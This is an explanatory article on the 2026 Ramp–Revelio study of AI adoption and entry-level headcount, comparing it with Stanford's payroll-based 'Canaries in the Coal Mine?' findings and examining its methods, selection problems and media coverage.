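# The Ramp–Revelio finding on entry-level jobs and the September 2026 debate over an AI jobs boom

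## The study, the headlines and the terms needed to read them

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to determine whether generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) adds jobs or removes them. Much of the argument concerns people at the start of their careers, for whom two American results seem to point in opposite directions. In June 2026, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reported that the firms spending most on AI per employee had about 12% more entry-level staff, averaged over the two years after adoption, than comparable firms that adopted later. In August 2025, three economists at Stanford University had reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to that of workers of the same age in the least exposed occupations.

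The two figures are close in size and opposite in sign, and both are described as "entry-level". Journalists applied that term to the Stanford result on the day it came out. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, wrote that entry-level employment had dropped 13% as a result of AI. But the Stanford economists had measured employment in an age group, regardless of job level, and the 13% was a relative fall, which can happen without anyone losing work. If employment in exposed occupations stays at 100 while employment in the comparison group grows from 100 to 115, the exposed group ends up 13% below the comparison group. The Stanford data also showed an absolute decline of 6%. The economists now call their findings descriptive facts, not causal estimates of AI's effect.

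The headlines sharpened the contrast further. An essay on the journalist Derek Thompson's website was titled *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*. Ramp's economist chose the headline "We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs". Anyone who saw only those two headlines would reasonably conclude that one side had made a mistake.

In the Ramp paper, Kharazian and colleagues cite Stanford's estimate, which was by then 16%, note that it lacks data on which firms had adopted AI, and present their own work as filling that gap. Their conclusion on junior jobs is narrower than the headline. They write that their estimates count against the view that heavy AI use is already reducing junior employment "at adopting firms", which leaves open what happened to young people elsewhere.

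### Who produced the figures

Ramp is a US company that processes corporate card payments and bills for other businesses. Its records show which customers pay AI vendors, how much they pay and when they started. Revelio Labs estimates how many people each firm employs each month from public online professional profiles, which list people's employers, job titles and dates of employment. It weights the data because some kinds of workers post profiles more often than others. Kharazian and Stevens are employed by Ramp and Simon is Revelio's chief economist, so the researchers work for the companies whose data they analyse. Linking the two sources gave them a sample of 21,559 US firms.

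The other side consists of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research centre under the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and ADP, a payroll company. ADP handles pay for firms with more than 26 million US workers, roughly one in six. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, use only the records of firms that appear in every month from January 2021 onward, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Payroll records show who was paid, whereas profiles depend on what people choose to post and remember to update. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the Lab and ADP Research, ADP's economics arm, had expanded their partnership around a public dashboard for tracking the same pattern. Brynjolfsson told the magazine that the pattern, whatever it is, is not going away.

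### The order of events

- 26 August 2025: the Stanford economists publish their first version, with payroll data through July 2025 and the 13% figure. Lichtenberg (2025), in *First-of-its-kind Stanford study...*, covers it in Fortune the same day.
- 13 November 2025: in a new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, put the relative decline at 16%, with data through September.
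- 30 June 2026: the Ramp–Revelio working paper appears, together with a newsletter about it, Kharazian (2026), *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*.
- 12 August 2026: Stanford's economists revise their paper again. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no evidence of widespread job displacement, but put employment of young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less exposed young workers. This is a different measure from the one behind the 13% and 16%; on the new measure, the figure for July 2025 was 15%.
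- 4 September 2026: the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026*, reports a larger gain than forecasters expected, and unemployment holds at 4.1%. Most of the new jobs were in leisure and hospitality and in local government, according to Semafor's *US adds 162,000 jobs in August, beating expectations* (2026). On the same date comes The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*.
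- 7 September 2026, Labor Day in the United States: the economist and blogger Noah Smith discusses both the Ramp paper and The Economist's article in a post, Smith (2026), *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*.

The two optimistic headlines come from different months and are based on different data, though someone who saw both in September could easily take them for reports of one new study.

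Kharazian's newsletter "We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs" came out about ten weeks before Labor Day. Its subtitle qualifies the claim: "At least not in the overall sense, no promises on your specific job." Even "overall" is too broad, since the paper covers a selected group of firms with accounts at Ramp, not the whole economy. Ramp ran the same letter on its website under a plainer title, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*. The trade press covered the story within days. Hale (2026) reported it on 3 July in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*. The title says "eventually" because the extra staff appear only some six to twelve months after adoption.

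The line about a postponed apocalypse comes from an Economist article that does not use the Ramp study. The magazine drew on government statistics, LinkedIn, the job site Indeed, Goldman Sachs and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, to estimate that AI had created around a million American jobs. The version reprinted by the Australian outlet The Nightly does not mention Ramp, Revelio or Stanford. "Postponed" makes more sense beside the magazine's 14 May editorial, "Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse". The article links to that editorial in its opening sentence, as the extract in Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) shows.

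Smith argued that AI is not, so far, destroying jobs on balance. He cited the Ramp working paper from June as evidence from inside companies and The Economist's estimate as evidence from the economy at large. He already knew something of the study, because Kharazian and colleagues thank him for feedback on it. That evening, Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) discussed his post together with The Economist's article and the August jobs figures.

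### Terms

Headcount is the number of people a firm employs at a given moment, while hires are the people who join over a period. A firm with 100 employees that hires ten and loses ten still has a headcount of 100. A firm that hires nobody but keeps its staff may end the year with more employees than one that recruited constantly. The 12% in the Ramp study is a difference in headcount, but Kharazian uses the words interchangeably in the newsletter, saying in one place that entry-level headcount grew 12% and in another that entry-level hiring did. The paper reports no separate estimate for hires, although Revelio's data would allow one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two in the payroll records, and attribute the gap they find mainly to reduced hiring of young workers and much less to departures.

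Seniority and age are also easy to confuse. Revelio grades jobs on a seven-level scale, and Kharazian and colleagues count the lowest two levels as entry-level. A 45-year-old who changes career and takes a junior bookkeeping job is therefore entry-level in the Ramp study but outside Stanford's group of young workers, while the reverse is true of a 25-year-old who manages a team. Entry-level workers make up 42% of staff at the average firm that adopted AI and 50% at the average firm that never did, far more than recent graduates alone could account for. The newsletter nonetheless presents the result as good news for young people, and suggests that firms are looking to graduates and students for people who use AI well. That may be true, but the paper has no figures by age.

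Stanford's economists classify occupations by AI exposure, while Ramp's classify firms by AI adoption. An exposure score rates how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, or how often people already use AI for them. The main score in the Stanford study comes from ratings of occupational tasks by the language model GPT-4. The researchers then sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Suppose two firms each employ ten programmers, and one pays for AI coding tools while the other forbids them. All twenty programmers have the same exposure score, but only one firm has adopted AI. A firm that buys a lot of AI may also employ cleaners and electricians, whose work has little exposure.

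In the Ramp study, an adopter is a firm that spends at least $100 a month on AI vendors for three consecutive months. Five employees with $20 subscriptions are enough to meet that threshold, whether the firm has ten employees or a thousand. Kharazian and colleagues therefore also divide adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months, classing the top third as high-intensity and the rest as low-intensity. The 12% applies only to high-intensity adopters. The researchers found no statistically significant change in entry-level headcount among low-intensity adopters.

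To estimate what happened after adoption, they use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. Say that a group of firms adopts AI and goes from 100 employees to 115 over the next year, while a second group, without AI, goes from 100 to 105. Looking only at the adopters would suggest a gain of 15. The second group shows that some growth was probably coming anyway, so the estimate is

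(115 − 100) − (105 − 100) = 10.

The result depends on the choice of comparison group. Kharazian and colleagues use not-yet adopters, firms that take up AI later and serve as the comparison until they do. They reason that these firms resemble early adopters more closely than firms that never buy AI do. The Stanford comparison applies similar logic to young workers, comparing those in more exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones.

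The subtraction works only if both groups would have grown alike without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups grew alike before adoption. Suppose that in the year before adoption, too, the future adopters in the example had added 15 employees and the others 5. The method would then attribute to AI a gap of 10 that already existed. Such an earlier difference in growth is called a pre-trend. It is often a sign of selection, which means that firms choosing AI already differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. Kharazian and colleagues test each of eleven months before adoption and flag those in which the gap differs from its value just before adoption by more than chance would readily explain. They flag two of the eleven for entry-level headcount at high-intensity adopters and three for total headcount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge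 that more and less exposed occupations diverged somewhat before ChatGPT existed, particularly around the pandemic.

The Ramp estimates are in log points, which put firms of different sizes on one scale. The natural logarithm of headcount rises by 0.095 whether a firm grows from 10 employees to 11 or from 1,000 to 1,100, because both firms have grown by 10%. To convert an estimate b to a percentage, one calculates exp(b) − 1. For the entry-level estimate of 0.113, this gives 0.120, which is the 12% figure. The conversion makes little difference for small estimates, but the paper's estimate of 0.452 log points for total headcount at high-intensity adopters 24 months after adoption is a difference of 57%, not 45%.

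## Company spending records: how the Ramp–Revelio study worked and what it found

Ramp's payment records and Revelio's employment histories share no customer number, so Kharazian and colleagues matched them by web domain. They searched Revelio's data for exact matches to the domains in Ramp's customer records, including known aliases. When several Revelio entries shared a domain, they chose among them by name and size. Each Ramp customer could match only one Revelio company, and vice versa. Exact matching rarely links unrelated businesses, but it misses any firm whose domain differs between the two sources.

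The linked data are monthly and run from January 2021 to February 2026. The researchers stopped four months before publication because people take time to update their profiles, which makes the latest headcounts unreliable. A firm enters the analysis once it has spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp for six months in a row. After that, the researchers use only the months in which it spends at least that much and has at least five employees by Revelio's weighted count. The spending threshold excludes firms that have a Ramp account but do most of their buying elsewhere, and the employee minimum also removes a firm if it shrinks below five people.

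These rules left 21,559 firms. In the table below, adopters' figures are from the month before adoption, and never adopters' figures are from December 2024.

| | Never adopters | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Average entry-level headcount | 65.5 | 100.0 | 9.9 |
| Median growth over the previous 12 months | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
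| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 25.9% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |

The 12% figure comes from the last column. High-intensity adopters make up about one in thirteen firms in the sample, and most are small. Together they employed about 44,000 people just before adopting, compared with roughly 770,000 at the low-intensity adopters.

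### Adoption and intensity

To find AI purchases, the researchers classified vendors and, where they could, individual lines on a bill. They counted subscriptions to language models, coding agents (programs that write and edit software on instruction), image and video generators, AI search tools and rented graphics processors. They also counted payments for API access, which lets a company's own software call a model and which vendors usually charge for by volume. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) had already used Ramp's records to study whether firms replace freelancers with AI, but it had no data on employees.

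A firm's adoption month, G, is the first month of its earliest three-month run of spending at or above the $100 threshold. A firm that pays $150 in March and April, nothing in May, and $150 in each month from June to August therefore adopts in June. The three-month requirement excludes an employee's one-off experiment on a company card. Once a firm has adopted, it still counts as an adopter even if it later cancels everything.

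Kharazian and colleagues assign an intensity only to firms whose adoption came at least three months after they first qualified for the sample. A firm that was already paying AI vendors when its usable history began has no visible "before", so it drops out of the main analysis. For the rest, the formula is

intensity = (AI spending in months G, G+1 and G+2) ÷ (3 × headcount in month G−1).

A firm with 20 employees that spends $400, $600 and $800 in its first three months has an intensity of 1,800 ÷ 60, or $30 per employee per month.

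Both parts of the formula guard against circular reasoning. A company that does well for two years can afford more AI, so ranking firms by spending over the whole period would put successful firms in the top group because they succeeded. If the researchers had used headcount from after adoption instead of the month before, a firm that hired quickly would have lowered its own intensity. They also tried other measures, including total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of AI vendors. They chose spending per employee partly because firms that ranked higher on it also tended to buy coding agents and API access, and they report results only for that measure. In Ramp's letter about the paper, Kharazian concedes that the top third of spenders is not necessarily the ideal definition of good AI adoption, but says it correlates with what he wanted to capture.

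The formula makes small firms more likely to count as high-intensity. The $100 minimum comes to $20 per employee at a firm of five but only 50 cents at a firm of 200. This helps to explain why high-intensity adopters average 27 employees and low-intensity adopters 193. The two groups therefore differ in size as well as in how they use AI.

### Why never adopters make a poor comparison

Kharazian and colleagues chose not to compare adopters with the nearly 16,000 firms in the sample that never adopted AI, because the two groups differed in almost everything the researchers could measure. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of adopters but fewer than 10% of never adopters. Engineers made up 27% of staff at adopters and 19% at never adopters. By December 2025 more than half of the firms in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, had adopted AI, compared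 with about one in nine in accommodation and food services.

There was also a clear pre-trend, with adopters adding staff quickly in the year before adoption while headcount at companies that never adopted hardly moved. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found the same pattern among large companies that took up GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The early adopters had been hiring more workers even before the product launched.

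When the researchers instead charted headcount for all adopters and not-yet adopters, the two lines ran close together before adoption. But seven in ten of the adopters in that chart are low-intensity firms, and the match is less close for high-intensity adopters alone.

### The estimator

Firms in the study adopted AI in different months, so no single date divides "before" from "after". Economists long handled this by running one regression on all firms and months, with a variable that switches from zero to one when a firm adopts. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, explain that if the effect differs between early and late adopters, or changes over time, this regression returns a weighted sum of many separate effects. Some of the weights can be negative, so a large gain at one set of firms can pull the overall estimate down.

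Their alternative begins with small comparisons and averages them afterwards. A cohort is the set of firms that adopted in the same month. For a cohort that adopted in month g, the effect in a later month t is

ATT(g, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | adopted in g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | comparison group].

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated, E for an average, and Y for the outcome, here the logarithm of headcount. The first term is the cohort's average change since the month before it adopted. The second is the comparison group's change over the same period. The formula subtracts the second from the first for every cohort and month, as in the example with 115 and 105 employees.

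Callaway and Sant'Anna mainly use never-treated units as the comparison group, but allow not-yet-treated units instead. In the did package, the usual software for the method, "not yet treated" also includes never-treated units. Kharazian and colleagues use a narrower group. They compare each high-intensity cohort only with firms that have not adopted AI by month t but will later adopt it with high intensity, and they compare low-intensity cohorts only with later low-intensity adopters. Firms that never buy AI have no intensity, so they cannot enter either comparison.

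For high-intensity firms that adopted in January 2024, the one-year estimate compares their change in employment from December 2023 to January 2025 with the change at high-intensity firms that adopted in February 2025 or later. If the average adopter grew from 25 to 30 employees and the average comparison firm from 25 to 28, the logarithmic changes would be 0.182 and 0.113. The difference, 0.069, converts to 7.1%, which is how much larger 30 is than 28.

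The researchers also adjust for sector, because early adopters cluster in industries that may have grown faster anyway. Their software predicts headcount growth from a firm's sector and gives more weight to comparison firms from the sectors where the adopters are. The adjustment works if either the prediction model or the weighting model is right. Kharazian and colleagues tried adding further controls, including earlier growth, but left them out because they did little to bring the groups closer together before adoption.

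The estimate still depends on the assumption that, without AI, early and late adopters of a given intensity would have grown alike. According to Callaway and Sant'Anna, this assumption allows firms to time their adoption based on what they expect to gain from the treatment, but not on how they expect to fare without it. A start-up may therefore buy AI early because it expects AI to help it grow. But if it buys early because it has just raised money and is about to hire twenty people regardless, the estimated effect of AI will include those hires.

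### The estimates

The next table gives the main results for months 0 to 24 after adoption, in log points. Standard errors are in brackets and measure how far chance alone would typically move each estimate. An estimate about twice its standard error or more is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

| Headcount | High-intensity | As a percentage | Low-intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
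| Total | 0.097 (0.022) | 10.2% | −0.006 (0.016) |
| Entry-level | 0.113 (0.030) | 12.0% | −0.017 (0.018) |
| Above entry level | 0.074 (0.023) | 7.7% | 0.004 (0.016) |
| Managers and above | 0.065 (0.020) | 6.7% | 0.010 (0.015) |
| Engineering | 0.070 (0.031) | 7.3% | −0.004 (0.023) |
| Entry-level engineering | 0.061 (0.026) | 6.3% | −0.012 (0.023) |
| Sales | 0.098 (0.027) | 10.3% | −0.005 (0.017) |
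| Administration | 0.075 (0.021) | 7.8% | −0.001 (0.019) |
| Customer service | 0.061 (0.025) | 6.3% | −0.020 (0.019) |
| Operations | 0.022 (0.021) | 2.2% | 0.000 (0.016) |

High-intensity adopters had more staff than their comparison firms at every level of seniority and in nearly every function. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6% to 19% for entry-level headcount and about 5% to 15% for total headcount. These intervals largely overlap, so the estimates in this table give little support to the claim in Ramp's letter that entry-level headcount grew "even faster" than the rest.

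Kharazian and colleagues found better evidence for that claim when they separately estimated changes in each category's share of a firm's staff instead of headcount. At high-intensity adopters, the entry-level share rose by 1.15 percentage points (0.58) relative to the comparison firms, while the share of managers and above fell by 1.52 points (0.62). At low-intensity adopters, the entry-level share fell by 0.52 points (0.26), while the share of managers and above rose by 0.66 points (0.27). Both changes in the entry-level share are barely significant at the 5% level, and the researchers tested more than a dozen shares, so one or two could be significant by chance. If the pattern is real, light and heavy AI use are associated with opposite shifts in the mix of staff, and most adopting firms shifted away from juniors.

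None of the changes in the table is statistically significant for low-intensity adopters. But the interval for their entry-level headcount runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 2%, so a modest loss of junior jobs at these larger firms remains possible.

Kharazian and colleagues see no strong relation between how exposed a job function seems to AI and how its headcount changed. Customer service and programming, two standard examples of exposed work, both grew at high-intensity adopters, which does not fit a simple account of substitution in which firms cut the jobs that AI can do. Operations was the only job category with no detectable growth. But most of the growth came from one sector, information, where high-intensity adopters gained 13.4%.

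The researchers also compared adopters with never adopters, a design they had rejected for their main analysis. In that version low-intensity adopters gain as well, by 0.063 (0.011), or about 6.5%. Most of that gain is probably selection, because these companies had been pulling away from never adopters in all eleven earlier months tested, and the gain disappears when the comparison is with not-yet adopters. For high-intensity adopters, the entry-level estimate against never adopters is 0.109 (0.017), almost the same as the 0.113 in the main design, and none of the eleven earlier months shows a significant gap. The 12% estimate therefore does not depend on which of these two comparison groups the researchers chose, although both versions could be wrong in the same direction if adopters buy AI just as they start to expand.

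### How the gap widened

Kharazian and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for each month since adoption. For total headcount at high-intensity adopters, it is 0.003 log points in the month of adoption and 0.020 three months later. It rises to 0.071 (about 7%) at month 6, 0.188 (about 21%) at month 12, 0.277 (about 32%) at month 18 and 0.452 (about 57%) at month 24. The paper charts the monthly estimates for entry-level headcount but doesn't give the figures.

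The later figures come from far fewer firms. A firm needs three months of recorded AI spending to receive an intensity rating, and the data end in February 2026, so the last rated adopters started in December 2025. They can serve as comparison firms that have not yet adopted until November 2025, and after that no comparison firms remain. Only firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, can therefore contribute to the estimate for month 24. The researchers note that the confidence intervals are wider for the later months.

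This also complicates the claim that the gains "compounded". The month-3 estimate includes firms that adopted in 2023, 2024 and 2025, whereas the month-24 estimate includes only early adopters. In a hypothetical case with two equally large cohorts, the early one gains 30% immediately and the late one gains 5%, and both gains then hold steady. If the data end before the late cohort's first anniversary, the average rises from 17.5% at month 3 to 30% at month 18, although no firm's gain has changed. Callaway and Sant'Anna warn of this problem and give an example in which every cohort's effect shrinks over time while the average appears to rise. Their remedy is to follow only the cohorts that are present throughout, but Kharazian and colleagues do not report such an estimate. The changing mix of firms is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the average starts close to zero with all cohorts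 included, but it could well explain some of the steep climb in the second year.

### What the 12% measures

The headline figure of 10% for the two years is much smaller than the 57% gap in total headcount by month 24 because it is an average. It combines all the cohort-by-month effects from month 0 to month 24, including the early months when there was almost no effect.

The average also gives those early months extra weight. Kharazian and colleagues call it a "simple" aggregate, which in the did package means that each cohort is weighted by its size in every month for which it has an effect. Every cohort contributes its first months, but only the oldest contribute months 20 to 24. If all 25 months counted equally, a rough interpolation of the published path gives an average near 0.19 log points, about twice the 0.097 in the table. The path passes 0.097 between months 7 and 8. The package's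 guide advises against the simple average in most applications for a different reason. Early cohorts supply more months of data, so they count too heavily. The guide recommends averaging within each cohort first and then across cohorts.

The 10% and 12% therefore describe an average gap over the period, but most reports presented them as growth by the end of it. According to Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026), top spenders expanded their staff by 10% "over two years" and raised entry-level hiring by 12%. Dunham (2026), in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, described the result in much the same way. This reading is understandable, since Kharazian and colleagues themselves write that these firms "grew headcount 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption". Ramp's letter similarly places the 1.15-point change in the entry-level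 share at the end of the 24 months, although it is also an average over them.

That wording omits that the 10% is a difference from comparison firms, which were growing too. Total growth of only 10% over two years would have been a marked slowdown for adopters. The median high-intensity adopter had grown by 8.9% in the year before it bought AI, and at that pace it would have grown by almost 19% over the next two years. Kharazian was more accurate in an interview with Dunham, where he said that adopters' growth accelerates relative to firms that have not adopted yet.

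The effect amounts to only a few people at each firm. The average high-intensity adopter had 9.9 entry-level employees before adoption, so a 12% difference is about 1.2 more than it would otherwise have had. The study's estimate works out slightly higher, at 1.3, because the researchers take the logarithm of entry-level headcount plus one to keep firms with no junior employees in the data. Across the whole staff of 27, a 10.2% difference is between two and three people.

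The cost of the AI is smaller still. At the group's average of $33.67 per employee, a firm of that size would pay about $900 a month, while the extra two or three employees would cost around $28,000 a month at the group's average salary. This gap is one reason *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), by outside researchers, questions whether the AI purchases caused the growth. However, a cheap tool can be worth far more than it costs, and spending rises after the first three months, according to Ramp's letter.

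### How the authors explain it

Kharazian and colleagues interpret the slow start as a learning curve. In their view, firms have reason to expand only after they have found uses for the tools, settled on good practices and built AI into their routines. Kharazian also told Dunham that workforce changes take time to work through an organisation. The two explanations are hard to separate in headcount data, because even a firm that decided to expand on the day it bought AI would need months to advertise jobs, interview candidates and hire them.

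He attributes the flat result for low-intensity adopters to how little they use AI. Many have "a chatbot subscription here and there", he told Dunham, which is not built into their work and does not make them much more productive. If he is right, AI has no effect until a company's use passes some minimum level. The data fit that explanation, but the groups also differ in size, sector and earlier growth, and the researchers did not compare light and heavy spenders that were alike in those respects.

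Kharazian argues in the letter that AI can lead a firm to hire more people by lowering its fixed costs. A small company may have no engineering or finance team, and hiring one is expensive before it brings in any revenue. If AI lets the company build software or handle its accounts without that team, it can enter lines of business it could not afford before and hire people to run them. Economists call this a scale effect. AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of output, but output grows enough that total employment rises. This would explain why the estimates show growth in sales and administration as well as in engineering.

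He also explains the entry-level result by firms' search for people who use AI well. He told Dunham that recent graduates and students are already "AI native", and he writes that hiring managers told him similar things while he was working on the paper. The study did not measure AI skills, so it cannot test this explanation directly. One of its estimates fits the explanation poorly. Entry-level engineers, the juniors most likely to work with coding agents, did not increase as a share of staff at high-intensity adopters; the estimate is 0.015 percentage points (0.39). On these figures, nearly all of the rise in the entry-level share came from junior jobs outside engineering. Firms may want AI skills in those jobs too, but the pattern would look the same if growing companies needed more sales and support staff.

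In the paper's conclusion, Kharazian and colleagues write that "the mechanism remains unresolved". They say the growth could come from faster product development, more productive salespeople, automated customer support, quicker analysis, better targeting or new business lines, but they do not know which. They add that firms that have worked it out have no incentive to publish how.

Kharazian nevertheless advises young people choosing between two otherwise similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow faster. A jobseeker benefits from joining a growing firm whether or not AI caused the growth. But the jobseeker would also need to know how much the firm spends on AI, because seven in ten adopters in the study were low-intensity, and those grew no faster than similar firms that had not yet adopted AI.

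According to the letter, updates will follow as more data arrive. Later versions could settle some of these questions, since firms that adopted in 2024 and 2025 will by then be two full years past adoption. No update has appeared so far. In late July 2026, EconPapers listed the June paper as the only one in the *Ramp Economics Lab Working Papers* series. At the beginning of December, the website of Ramp Economics Lab, Kharazian's research group at the company, still dated the study to June and gave the same figures of 10.2% and 12.0%.

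## What the Ramp–Revelio result can and cannot show

### Firms that buy AI when they are about to expand

The companies Kharazian's team studied chose whether and when to buy AI, rather than being assigned it at random. Those that bought it were already growing faster, with the median adopter growing by 6.0% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% for the median firm that never adopted. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, one of the first reports on the study, cautioned that many of the firms were start-ups or venture-backed companies with "an imperative to grow".

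Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, a company that sells AI training and advice, put the objection more bluntly. "Fast-growing firms hire people," he said on his podcast, in remarks that appear in SmarterX's *True or False*. He asked whether those firms hire as many people as they would have three years ago. In his example, a company growing 40% adds 30 employees today where it would once have added 300. Without an answer, he said, the research is "basically meaningless".

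That goes too far, because difference-in-differences exists to answer this kind of question. If AI had reduced a firm's hiring from 300 to 30, similar firms without AI would still have hired 300, and the estimate would have been strongly negative. Roetzer has a better point about output. Kharazian and colleagues have no sales figures, so they cannot tell whether a firm that gained 10% in staff also doubled its revenue and now needs far fewer people per dollar earned. Their comparison firms are not free of AI either, since employees may use free chatbots or pay for their own accounts, and a firm that spends $90 a month counts as not having adopted. The study therefore measures the effect of starting to pay for AI, which is a smaller step than going from no AI to AI.

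The researchers address the selection problem by comparing adopters with firms that adopt later with the same intensity. "Even when we compare firms that are growing at similar rates, their growth accelerates," Kharazian told Dunham. He also told Fortune that many of the firms were already growing fast and grew even faster after adoption.

But growth would also accelerate if firms bought AI because they were about to expand. Take two start-ups with 25 employees each. One raises money in January, buys coding agents in February and has 35 employees a year later. The other raises money a year later, buys the same tools and then grows in the same way. Until February the two have the same hiring records. A year on, the method shows a 40% gain from AI, even if AI had nothing to do with either company's hiring. Using later adopters may make this problem worse, since each serves as a comparison only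 until it buys AI, and so only during the quiet period before its own expansion.

Funding is the most obvious factor that could cause a firm both to buy AI and to hire. In the newsletter, Kharazian writes that who funded a company predicts AI adoption better than its sector does. He attributes this to networks of investors and founders who pass on the habit of using AI, and says that technology companies in California are more likely to use it than similar ones in New York. If networks alone determined when a firm bought AI, the timing would have little to do with its hiring plans, and the comparison would be fairly safe. But investors also provide the money for salaries. The main estimates adjust for sector but not for funding, and the researchers report no estimate that accounts for when a firm last raised money.

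They also argue that their interpretation is stronger because the firms that use AI most have the largest gains. That pattern is some evidence for their view, since if any purchase of AI were just a sign of coming expansion, low-intensity adopters should have grown faster too, and they did not. However, a company with fresh capital and big plans is likely to spend more per employee on new tools, so selection could also produce this pattern.

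The paper does not apply its method to other purchases that growing companies make, such as design software or cloud storage, though Ramp already has the data to do so. If firms that spend heavily on those products also have 10% more staff than later buyers, AI probably has little to do with the result.

Other researchers have faced the same difficulty. Gusto, a payroll company, found headcount gains at very small businesses that use AI, but warned that "early adopters may differ in ways we can't observe", according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared each Danish firm's employment with the path it was already on, and found that employment at adopters fell below that path. This method accounts better for earlier growth, but it would also miss a change in a firm's plans at the time it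 adopted AI.

### The months before adoption

Kharazian and colleagues call their check on total headcount "less clean" for high-intensity adopters, where three of eleven months are flagged, than for low-intensity adopters, where none are. Two months are flagged for entry-level headcount at high-intensity adopters.

Chance alone would flag about one month in twenty. If the months were independent, three or more flags out of eleven would turn up about 1.5% of the time, and two or more about 10%. But the months share a base month and many of the same firms, so one odd value in the base month can produce several flags at once, and the odds of a false alarm are higher than those percentages. Even so, the three flags for total headcount are a reason to doubt that early and late adopters were growing alike, and the two for entry-level staff are weaker evidence of the same problem.

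A month without a flag is only mildly reassuring. If the standard error for a month were 0.02, a gap of almost 0.04 log points, about two fifths of the main estimate of 0.097, could go unflagged.

On this check, sales, customer service, entry-level engineering and the group of managers and above have no flagged months at high-intensity adopters, and all of them still show gains of between 6% and 10%. If an earlier difference in growth explained all the gains, it should be visible in at least some of these categories. However, the researchers flag four months for employees with bachelor's degrees and five for those with MBAs, so the reported gains for those two groups deserve less trust.

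The comparison with never adopters does worse for total headcount at high-intensity firms, with flags in eight of eleven months. Its estimated gain is also larger, at 12.6%, probably because it includes growth that was already under way. Entry-level headcount at the same firms has no flags against never adopters. This version is also the more precise of the two, with nearly 16,000 comparison firms, so the absence of flags is stronger evidence here. The entry-level result is therefore better supported than the total, although neither check would catch the start-ups in the example above, which grew alike until one of them raised money.

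### Sectors, customers and dates

When Kharazian and colleagues estimate the effect separately by sector, only Information shows a statistically significant gain at high-intensity adopters. The table shows their total headcount estimates converted to percentages, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Sector group | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 13.4% | 1% to 27% |
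| Professional and technical services | 7.1% | −3% to 18% |
| Finance and insurance | −3.0% | −17% to 14% |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.5% | −9% to 8% |
| Health, education and public services | 5.3% | −21% to 40% |
| Consumer, administrative, property and other services | −1.2% | −9% to 7% |

Outside Information, the intervals are too wide to be very informative. In health and education, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of a fifth of the staff to a gain of two fifths. The table doesn't show that AI adds jobs only at technology companies, because even the difference between Information (0.126 log points) and consumer services (−0.012) falls just short of significance. The researchers warn against that reading and point out that AI tools may simply be slower to spread in other industries. The overall 10% figure also isn't evidence about hospitals or shops.

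The sample also leans towards office work. Dunham wrote that the research covered only white-collar workers. The paper sets no such limit, but it says the sample probably skews towards "tech-forward firms and knowledge work". It describes the firms as a "selected, business-spend-active firm population", which is far from a random sample of American employers.

The comparison firms run out after November 2025, so the estimates also can't reflect how companies have used AI tools released since then. The largest figures rest on especially few comparison firms. When a firm that adopted in November 2023 reaches month 24, in November 2025, the only firms left to compare it with are those that adopted in December 2025. The 57% gap at month 24 is therefore between companies that bought AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release and companies that waited much longer, in some cases three years. Firms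 that waited so long may have more in common with never adopters, which were growing slowly all along. The estimates for months 6 to 12 draw on more firms and are more reliable.

### Counting workers instead of firms

The estimates describe the average firm, counting a company with five employees as much as one with five thousand. This is a sensible way to study how firms behave, but the effect on the number of jobs also depends on firm size, and high-intensity adopters are small.

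The calculation below does not appear in the paper. It multiplies the number of firms in each group by their average headcount before adoption, then applies the main firm-level estimates to the result.

| | Firms | Average headcount | Employees | Estimate | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity, all staff | 1,664 | 26.7 | 44,429 | 10.2% | +4,526 |
| Low-intensity, all staff | 3,969 | 193.4 | 767,605 | −0.6% | −4,592 |
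| **Both groups, all staff** | 5,633 | | 812,034 | | **−66** |
| High-intensity, entry-level | 1,664 | 9.9 | 16,474 | 12.0% | +1,971 |
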